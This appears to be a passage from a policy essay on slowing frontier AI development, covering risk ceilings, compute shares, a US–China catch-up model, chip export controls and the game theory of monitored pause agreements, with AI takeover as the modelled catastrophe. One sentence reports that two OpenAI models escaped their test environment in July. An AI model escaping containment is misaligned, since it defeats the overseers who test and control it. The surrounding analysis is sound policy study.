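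The 75 percent chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario comes from the proposal's worked example, where catastrophe means an irreversible AI takeover. In that example, safety cases reduce the chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Both numbers are the group's judgments, and the group says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard AI is to make safe.

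A limit of 1 percent a month per company also allows more total risk the longer development takes, and the rule is meant to slow development. A 40 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which three companies at 1 percent a month each would reach in 17 months. If the rule stretched the period to 30 months, their combined chance of causing a catastrophe would be 59 percent, and meeting the 40 percent target would require an average below 0.6 percent a month per company. A limit on total risk would avoid this problem, although a company might then use up its allowance early.

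A government may also want to promise that development won't fall too far behind, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US stopped. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when a regulator can keep both promises. A strict ceiling needs a certain amount of safety knowledge, and knowledge takes time:

shortest possible time = ln(h/c) / fastest monthly learning

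where h is the monthly hazard of running the final model without any new safety knowledge and c is the ceiling. In his scenario, h is about 57 times c, so the numerator is 4.05. With all compute in safety research, knowledge grows by 0.236 a month, and reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. A deadline of 30 months (18 at full speed plus a year's delay) leaves room for this. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no rule can meet both limits.

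Gan finds a policy that meets both if productivity is at least 69 percent of his assumed value. Under this policy, the developer spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path and puts all its spare compute into safety. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. Between 57 and 69 percent, he can't tell whether any policy would meet both.

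A regulator that doesn't know how productive safety research is has to choose whether low productivity will lengthen the delay or increase the danger. At half the assumed productivity, Gan's ceiling delays development by 25 months, and at a quarter, by 52. A government that sees a rival catching up would probably abandon it well before then. Compute shares fix how long development takes, whatever researchers learn, but leave the danger unknown. If safety research achieves nothing, a set of compute shares that uses the full year of delay raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous models. A 21-month lag, the counterpart of the nine-month rule in his model, raises it by 16.8 points.

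Gan finds that compute shares reduce the chance of catastrophe in all ten versions of how safety research might work, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranges from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. This favours starting with compute shares, which auditors can check now, and adding a ceiling when assessors have a record that others can test.

### Cost, capture and measurement

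The technology industry's main complaint is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues more convincingly in Keith's report that conflicting state rules are hardest on small firms, some of which may withdraw from a state because they can't afford to comply. This is a good reason for common definitions but a poor reason to oppose frontier rules, because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations leaves small firms out and the few companies above it can afford lawyers. The proposals that take most of a developer's research compute, however, would be very expensive, and only a substantial risk of catastrophe could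 justify them.

Companies may also capture the regulator. They know more than officials do, can hire those officials, and will press assessors to call their models safe. The AI Futures Project accepts this and adds that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, since nobody can prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. Simple rules are harder to abuse. If every company has to use a quarter of its compute for published safety research, an exception for one is easy to spot. Simple rules can also be wasteful, and the largest companies might lobby for ones that only they can meet. But the events in Colorado and Utah suggest that political pressure in the United States is currently mostly for weaker rules.

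The hardest problem with a risk ceiling is that AI risk is poorly measured. American aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, and regulators can compare that figure with decades of flights. There is no such record for AI takeovers, so regulators cannot check an estimate of 1 percent a month. METR's own risk report gives no numerical estimates of risk. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that developers probably won't produce convincing safety cases. If so, a regulator that insisted on one would in effect be ordering a pause.

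Compliance with the simpler rules is easier to measure. An auditor can count how much compute goes to customers without knowing the probability of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project suggests testing a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent now, while mistakes do little harm, so that companies and auditors can learn what they can check before anyone has to rely on it.

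## What happens when one country slows and its rival does not

The usual objection to national rules is that they bind only one country. If the United States makes its developers slow down and China doesn't, China may take the lead, and the most capable AI would then come from developers that American auditors can't visit. The strength of this objection depends on how far behind China is and how much its progress relies on American research.

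*Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's November 2026 working paper, models a leading country and a follower. Gan treats these as generic roles, but several key inputs come from the AI Futures Project's judgments about the United States and China. His results are not forecasts, but show what would follow from those judgments and his own assumptions.

### How the leader and the follower advance

Capability F runs from 0 at the start of Gan's 18-month scenario, when AI automates software engineering, to 1 at the end, when it outperforms top experts. The leader's monthly progress is

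φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

where K is the leader's compute, x is the share it spends on capability research, and ε is the research elasticity. φ(F) is how productive research is with the help of models at capability F. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1 while compute also grows, so progress accelerates. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and only 3 months to cover the second. Gan assumes that those last 3 months contain three quarters of the danger.

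The follower's monthly progress has two parts:

own research + δ × (F − F_B)

where F_B is the follower's capability and δ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. It can read published methods, steal code, or train its models on the answers of the leader's models, a technique called *distillation*. The AI Futures Project thinks that much of China's progress comes from distillation and from algorithms that Americans discovered. In the model, this learning is fastest when the gap is wide and stops when the gap closes, because the follower has nothing left to copy.

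### Catching a leader that has stopped

A simpler version of the model, which assumes the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a, shows how long a leader could stop before the follower caught up. Suppose the leader advances one unit of capability a month and the follower, six units behind, advances at the same speed. The follower gains 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from the leader, so δ is 0.8/6, or about 0.133.

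When the leader stops, the gap G shrinks by a + δG a month. The sum of G and a/δ then shrinks at the constant rate δ:

G(t) + a/δ = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt)

where G₀ is the gap at the moment the leader stops. The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero, which happens after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

In the example, δG₀/a is 4, so T is ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months. If the follower made all its progress through its own research, it would need only six months. A follower that relies on copying takes longer because it slows as it closes the gap, until it is advancing at a fifth of its earlier speed.

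Gan's full model, in which compute and research productivity grow, also has a catch-up time of 12 months, but that figure is an input. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project's judgments, then solved for the share of the follower's initial progress that comes from the leader, which was 81 percent. The project put the lag at 4 to 8 months. In the simpler formula, a 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94 percent if the lag is 4 months and 58 percent if it is 8.

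The 81 percent figure also implies that the follower's own research is very weak, equal to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its compute. The table shows how the catch-up time falls if the follower does more of its own research. The lag is six months in every row, and the compute column is calculated from the research elasticity of one half.

| Initial progress that comes from the leader | Compute that matches the follower's own research, as a share of the leader's | Time to catch a stopped leader |
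|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 months |
| None | 50% | 6.0 months |
| None | 100% | 4.4 months |

Chinese developers probably have more than a sixtieth of the compute of American ones. If they could do as much original research as a tenth of American compute allows, they would catch up in eight or nine months. They may do less now because copying is easier, but they would have a strong reason to switch to original research if there were nothing new to copy. The model doesn't include this switch, so 12 months seems to overstate how long they would take to catch up.

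### Measured gaps in 2026

Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Gan's figure of six months is therefore reasonable as a typical lag, though the lag at a given time could be quite different.

Scores from later in the year also show a clear American lead. In September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The best models that anyone could download were Chinese. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). A lead in points doesn't convert neatly into a lead in months. The top American score had been 53 earlier that month, so one release can change the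 gap a lot.

Public scores can also leave out the best models. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July was an unreleased system more capable than the company's newest product. Chinese developers may hold models back too. No benchmark can measure how long catching up would take, because no leader has yet stopped long enough for a follower to do it.

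### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down can keep its lead indefinitely if it still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader's speed is v, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ. In the simple example, if the leader halves its speed to 0.5 units a month, its lead shrinks from 6 units towards 2.25. As the lead shrinks, the follower has less to learn from the leader and eventually slows to 0.5 units a month as well.

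An important reply to the objection is that an American slowdown also slows China if China depends heavily on American research. But the slowdown reduces the leader's safety margin. With a lead of 2.25 units, the leader could stop for only about 7 months before losing that lead, down from 12.

In the full model, the leader keeps its lead if it spends at least 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research. That is far less than the 5 percent that the AI Futures Project's compute rule would leave. If the leader spends only 0.5 percent on capability research and a quarter of its compute on safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is low because Gan assumes the follower's own research is weak. If that research were as strong as in the table's third row, the leader would need about 9 percent, and under the AI Futures Project's rule it would lose its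 lead if development went on long enough.

### Rules that protect the leader and endanger the world

Gan also tests the domestic rules from the previous section against a follower that keeps racing. For the leader alone, a risk ceiling lowers the chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and a rule that only older models may assist AI research lowers it to 68 percent. When Gan includes the follower, both rules make the world more dangerous.

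| Leader's policy | Global chance of catastrophe | Part caused by the follower | Global chance if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 16% | 99% |
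| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| Only older models may assist research | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |

The ceiling and the older-model rule do badly because they slow the leader late, when its models are most capable. At full speed, the leader passes through the most dangerous stage in about three months, while the follower is still behind. Under the ceiling, the leader stays there much longer and the follower reaches the same stage, so both programmes are dangerous at once. The follower's models are nearly as capable as the leader's but less safe, because Gan assumes the follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate. Fixed compute shares spread the delay over the whole period, so more of it comes while both countries' models are still fairly harmless.

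The AI Futures Project reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. It wants most of the slowdown to come late, because by then capable models can help with safety research and the risk of rushing is highest. This makes sense if the rival is far behind or also slows down. The group would relax its ceiling if China sped up, whereas Gan's ceiling stays fixed whatever the follower does. His result is therefore a good argument against a rigid ceiling but a weak one against a ceiling that the government adjusts.

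The encouraging results in the table also depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. Without this assumption, as the last column shows, a 12-month pause leaves a 94 percent chance of catastrophe, because the follower eventually reaches the same dangerous capabilities with poor safety knowledge. The chance would fall to 62 percent if the follower did safety research at the leader's full-speed rate, and to 47 percent if it kept its slower programme but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress. This gives the leader a selfish reason to publish its safety research, as the AI Futures Project's compute rule would require.

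A unilateral pause also achieves less if AI develops more slowly, because a year's lead is then a smaller part of the race. If the dangerous period lasted 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best unilateral pause would still leave a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, even assuming that the first arrival ends all danger.

### Two ways to widen the gap

A country that wants more time to slow down can try to hold its rival back. In Gan's model, the follower normally catches up in 12 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises that to 13.5 months, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises it to 14.9 months. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the global chance of catastrophe falls from 29 percent to 24 percent in the first case and 18 percent in the second.

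Chip export controls mainly affect the follower's own research. With a research elasticity of one half, the follower's research compute would have to fall by 44 percent to slow its own research by a quarter. That is a large cut to expect from export controls, and it would gain only an extra month and a half. The follower probably does more of its own research than this assumes, in which case the gain would be larger.

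Better security at AI companies can limit what the follower learns from the leader. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China might get superhuman AI soon after they do. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. Gan doesn't model what security would cost, and companies can't easily stop distillation while they sell access to their models.

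### What chip export controls have done

The United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, and these also apply to firms outside the United States. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account in The Cairo Review, one aim was to slow China's progress towards AI that matches human abilities. Later controls added high-bandwidth memory.

The government has both relaxed and tightened these rules since. In May 2025 it withdrew a rule that would have limited chip exports to much of the world, two days before it was due to take effect. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Yet Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its August 2026 sales forecast, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes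 Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). In November, Trump suggested the United States could allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

Chinese customers have also found ways around the controls. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes two:

- **Smuggling.** A buyer orders chips for use in another country and sends them on to China. In one case, according to an American indictment, smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies.
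- **Renting.** A Chinese company pays for computing time on Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre, for example in Malaysia, so the chips never enter China.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, add that Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude wrote much of this part of their article.)

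The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

The government responded to both methods on 16 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and data centres with American AI chips must check their customers more strictly. These rules matter for any American slowdown because if American developers bought less compute, data-centre owners would look for other customers, and without the checks some of the spare capacity could end up speeding up Chinese research. The rules are only weeks old, so nobody can yet tell how well they work.

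### Whether the controls slow China

Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in compute, and credits both export controls and innovation by their companies. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits from the controls, so its view isn't neutral. Still, a country that can't freely buy the best chips plausibly has less compute than it otherwise would.

Having less compute doesn't necessarily slow progress to the same degree. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that was reportedly cheap to train and could compete with American models on many tasks. Many people took this as evidence that export controls had failed, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued soon afterwards that R1 made the controls even more important. Both conclusions go too far. R1 showed that a developer with limited compute can follow closely behind the frontier,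 as Gan's model predicts when the follower learns mostly from the leader. It provided little evidence of how fast DeepSeek could advance with nobody ahead of it.

The controls may also speed up China's own chip industry. Chinese AI companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which gives those suppliers income and experience. But Chinese manufacturers can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so having guaranteed customers doesn't solve their hardest production problem. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West will lose half of its advantage at such bottlenecks in five to ten years, and making it last ten would require better enforcement.

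Beijing's behaviour suggests the controls are hurting China now. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop the spiral of new controls. A government that expected to gain from the controls overall would have less reason to resist them. This is only modest evidence, though, because such a government could still object to the limits on its trade with third countries.

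US export controls on chips could slow China for several years but leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Whether they are worthwhile depends on when the dangerous period comes. If AI automates software engineering between 2027 and 2030, as the AI Futures Project's median estimates suggest, a temporary advantage in chips might last through that period. If automation takes until the 2040s, China might no longer need American chips by then, partly because of the controls.

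### Who wants to slow down, and on what terms

The AI Futures Project wants national rules first and an international agreement as soon as possible after that. It thinks China might follow the American example because China also wants AI to be safe. If China doesn't, the United States would still gain experience of enforcing such rules, and could speed up again before China caught up. Speeding up in time would depend on the government noticing how close China is, which is difficult because it is uncertain how long China would need to catch up. The group thinks American restraint alone can gain only about a year, while an agreement could gain several years and perhaps decades.

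Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* also starts at home. It proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then having the industry coordinate its pace, and finally cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But Amodei doesn't want to give up the American lead. The Decoder reports that in a June essay he called for a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains, deny them to adversaries and tighten chip controls. His position is consistent in Gan's terms, since a wider gap gives the leader more time to slow down safely.

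In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune that they don't want a pause now but want to be able to slow down later. That makes the letter easier to support than a unilateral slowdown, but it leaves open what the United States should do if China refuses to take part. OpenAI also leaves this open in its proposal for federal rules, which says democratic processes, not any single company, should decide the pace.

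The Trump administration rejects a slowdown but wants to limit China's access to chips. Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. His officials disagree about how strict those limits should be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of holding up stricter rules, and the November order carried an unusual note that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

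Dodge and Hochberg support controls on chips, cloud access, software and talent, and want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible with those controls in place. They argue that China is behind, so it gains whenever others slow down, and that China would break any agreement, while American courts would enforce the agreement at home. Their argument against one-sided restraint is reasonable if China advances mostly through its own research. If China advances mostly by learning from American companies, faster American progress also speeds up China, and stolen or copied models may arrive there before anyone knows how to make them safe.

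Chinese officials call for international cooperation but haven't offered to slow down alone. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither statement limits how fast anyone develops AI.

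China's foreign ministry called the new chip rules "economic coercion", and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China also has leverage, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of November. The export controls could therefore make it harder to persuade China to slow down, even though they would give the United States more time to slow down alone.

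## When rival states can agree to limit AI

In Gan's scenario, a leader that pauses alone has about a year before the follower overtakes it. Two countries that pause together can do so for longer, and nearly all the benefit of pausing together comes from the extra time. Gan finds that a 12-month mutual pause with safety research leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 29 percent for a unilateral pause of the same length. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7 percent, and one of 36 months to 2.3 percent. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If the follower instead completes its development, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79 percent chance.

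An agreement therefore has to last for years to be worth much, and throughout that time each country could gain by cheating.

### A race that neither country wants

Each country can pause or advance, so there are four possible outcomes. Gan gives each country the following payoffs, before the cost of monitoring.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
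| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

If the follower pauses, the leader gets 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by advancing. If the follower advances, the leader gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. The leader does better by advancing in both cases, and the follower faces the same numbers. Without monitoring, both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

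Gan values a country's survival at 1 and control over the strategic future at 4. The countries split that control equally unless only one of them advances, in which case that country gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. A *breakout*, a secret or open advance that the other side doesn't answer, is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that advances.

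Gan says no evidence guides the values of 1 and 4, and the other inputs are illustrative too. Whether a government would keep the agreement depends heavily on how dangerous it believes AI is. With the other inputs unchanged, a government that put the chance of catastrophe from a lone breakout above 34 percent would rather keep the agreement than break it, even if nobody were watching, but it would still race if it expected its rival to race. Persuading both governments that AI is dangerous could therefore partly replace inspections, provided each knows that the other is persuaded.

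### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Monitoring is the usual way out of this dilemma, but states seldom accept enough of it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that two rivals that both build weapons often end up about as strong relative to each other as before, so they could save money by agreeing not to build them. They argue that the main obstacle to such agreements is monitoring itself. It has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the rivals can't reach an agreement, even when both would like one.

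Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in great-power competition before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. They show in an online appendix that their main results still hold in a version of the model where both sides can arm. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) describes the same technical problem of proving compliance without helping foreign spies, but treats why adversaries negotiate at all as the first question to settle.

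An inspector who checks what a data centre is computing might also learn about the country's military uses of AI, the building's weak points, such as its power supply, or how the models work. If the follower's inspectors took home the leader's methods, the follower would catch up faster, and the leader would have less time to answer a breakout. Inspectors therefore need ways to confirm that a country is keeping to the limits without seeing everything else in the building.

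### The least monitoring that deters and the most that countries will buy

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if a country were cheating. The *response window* w is the time in which the other country can still answer a breakout effectively. A cheater escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw) and then gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts development and the cheater gets only the 1.0 of a race. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

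2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or

m ≥ 0.383/w

With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Inspectors would then have only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time, but that is enough to deter cheating because a country gains 0.7 if it gets away with it and loses 1.5 if it is caught.

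Each country pays 27 × m for monitoring in Gan's example. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than that, and m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two limits meet when

0.383/w = 0.056, which gives w = 6.89 months

If the window is shorter than this *critical window*, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

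Under these terms, a country that cheats still succeeds 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent, inspectors would have to make 0.19 findings a month, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The agreement holds because cheating is not worth the risk, so it could fail if a leader overestimated the chance of hiding a programme or cared much more about winning than Gan assumes.

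Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe. A rough way to include this loss is to add it to the price of monitoring. With a 12-month window, the agreement can start only if that price is less than 47 per unit of m. Resources already account for 27, so the loss of security must add less than 20. If it added as much as the resources do, the price would be 54 and no agreement would be possible.

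### How growing compute shortens the window

Gan uses the follower's catch-up time as the response window. Both countries stop improving their models during the pause, so the gap between them stays the same. But their compute still doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute for its secret research and needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Least monitoring that deters (findings per month) | Cost to each country | Payoff after paying |
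|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

By month 18.9, installed compute has grown about ninefold, which makes research about three times as fast with a research elasticity of one half. The catch-up time has so fallen to 6.89 months, although the follower is no closer to the leader than on the first day. After that, both countries would rather race for 1.0 than pay for enough monitoring.

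If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window is only 3.45 months and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. The planned 36-month pause then has 4.2 months left, which is how long a cheater would need to catch up. A state that starts cheating later can't catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start at all.

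Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader is slow to respond. If the leader needs one month to restart development after a finding, cooperation ends in month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, and with a two-month delay it ends in month 10.9. Faster growth in compute has a similar effect. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation ends in month 10.9 even if the leader can respond at once.

Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but an agreement could limit it. If both countries stopped installing AI chips during the pause, the follower's catch-up time would stay close to 12 months, and only better algorithms would shorten it. Inspectors who knew where most chips were might also force a cheater to use a small hidden stock, rather than secretly run its normal research programme as it does in Gan's game. In the simple catch-up formula from the previous section, a follower that could hide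 only a tenth of its research compute would need almost 20 months to catch up instead of 12.

### Rivals that are closer together

China would probably need less than 12 months to catch up, for the reasons given in the previous section. If the follower's initial catch-up time is 9.1 months, cooperation lasts only until month 8, and if it is 7.6 months, only until month 2.5. If it is six months, because the follower does all its own research, the agreement never starts at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. Lower monitoring costs matter most in these cases. At half the baseline, an agreement can start even if the follower has as much compute as the leader and needs 4.4 months to catch up.

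When the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Whether they can cooperate, and for how long, depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is a decisive lead, the agreement never starts. If it takes 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If it takes the full 18 months of Gan's scenario, cooperation lasts until month 22.8.

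The countries may also expect different results from a race. If the leader would end up with 60 percent of the control instead of half, the follower gains less from mutual restraint and more from a breakout, so cooperation ends in month 2.9. A strong leader therefore has a reason to offer the weaker side incentives to stay in the agreement, such as trade concessions or a share of the economic benefits of AI.

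Safety research can also make the agreement last longer. If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors can verify it, the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month mutual pause falls from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6 and extends cooperation to month 25.5. Verifying the safety programme would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer than 18.9 months unless that cost rose by more than 27 percent.

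### False alarms, mistrust and temporary leads

In Gan's game, findings are always true and both countries see them. Real inspectors would sometimes mistake a permitted training run for a breakout. If that happened once every five years on average, a three-year pause would have a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A government that restarted development after every alarm would end many agreements that nobody had broken. One that waited for better evidence would use up the time it had to respond. It might also ignore good evidence, because accusing the other side could destroy an agreement it wants to keep.

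Even with monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because neither country gains by pausing alone if it expects the other to advance. Countries therefore need some trust as well as inspections. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country is indifferent between complying and cheating when its rival complies, so the slightest doubt about the rival tips it towards cheating. Somewhat more monitoring leaves room for doubt. Under Gan's payoffs, with 0.045 findings a month at the start of the pause, a country should comply if it thinks the probability that its rival will comply is at least 52 percent. This monitoring would cost each country 1.2 instead of 0.86. Both could still afford it, but it would use up some of the money that the agreement needs later, when the window is shorter.

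Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing for 36 months, the follower would pass the leader's frozen level. But the leader's research is so much stronger that it would catch up after its scheduled restart and still finish first, in month 39.6. The breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack the leader's computer networks. If only finishing first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat in this scenario, but the leader might still have a reason to. Gan fixes the leader's window for cheating at 12 months, but if compute growth shortens that window too, cooperation could end in month 12.4.

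### Restarting and sanctions

A threat deters only if the country that makes it would carry it out. In the basic game, a country would carry out a threat to restart development if its rival cheated, because it gets a payoff of 1.0 by joining the race and only 0.6 by watching its rival win. But restarting punishes the cheater by making the world more dangerous for everyone, including the country that kept the agreement.

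This makes the threat hard to believe when the danger is very high. When racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, Gan finds that the leader would at first rather wait than restart, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months and cooperation holds until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28 percent chance, the threat is credible from the start but there is less to gain from cooperating. The agreement then lasts only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. An agreement seems easiest to keep when a race would be dangerous enough to avoid but not so dangerous that nobody would rejoin it.

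Sanctions could punish a cheater without adding a second race. Gan doesn't model them, but his payoffs allow a rough estimate of their effect. Suppose that when inspectors catch a cheater, the other country restarts development and also imposes sanctions, which lower the cheater's payoff from 1.0 to 0.5. The critical window then falls from 6.89 to 5.4 months, and cooperation lasts until about month 25.

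Sanctions would have to hurt quickly, though, because a breakout in the second year takes less than nine months. They also harm the country that imposes them, which may no longer want to use them once the cheating has happened. The United States already restricts advanced chips for China, so it could gain more leverage by promising to relax those controls than by threatening to tighten them. Relaxing them would be risky, however, because more chips would leave less time to respond to a breakout.

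### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state would see a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because the rival might use the system to dominate others or might lose control of it. The state would therefore sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and moving to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. States that expect such sabotage would have little reason to seek sole control. The three believe this standoff already exists to some extent, and want states to stabilise it by making clear how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

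Sabotage has two advantages over restarting development. It can stop the dangerous project instead of adding another, so a threat of sabotage might be credible even when a race would be close to suicidal. It might also work after the cheater has taken the lead, as long as the cheater hasn't yet used that lead to protect itself.

Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's AI work for this to succeed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state could miss a rival's real advance or mistake ordinary work for one. A breakthrough in algorithms may not need a new data centre, and a large data centre may only serve customers. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, examined what should trigger an attack.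 States that wait until AI is rapidly improving itself may act too late, but acting much earlier would mean sabotaging projects that look like normal commercial development.

An attack on another nuclear power's data centres could also start a war, and the damage might be temporary. The victim could restore the model from a copy elsewhere, replace the chips and move the next project underground. Covert cyberattacks are less likely to escalate, but they do less to warn other states, since the victim may think its training run simply failed.

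The threat of sabotage could make an agreement harder to reach. To verify a pause, each country has to declare where its chips are, which also gives its rival a list of targets. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off. A state that expects its rival to bomb its data centres has good reason to hide some of them, and hidden data centres are what inspectors most need to rule out. Sabotage is therefore more plausible as a last resort against a proven breakout than as a substitute for an agreement.

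### Plan A and MIRI's draft agreement

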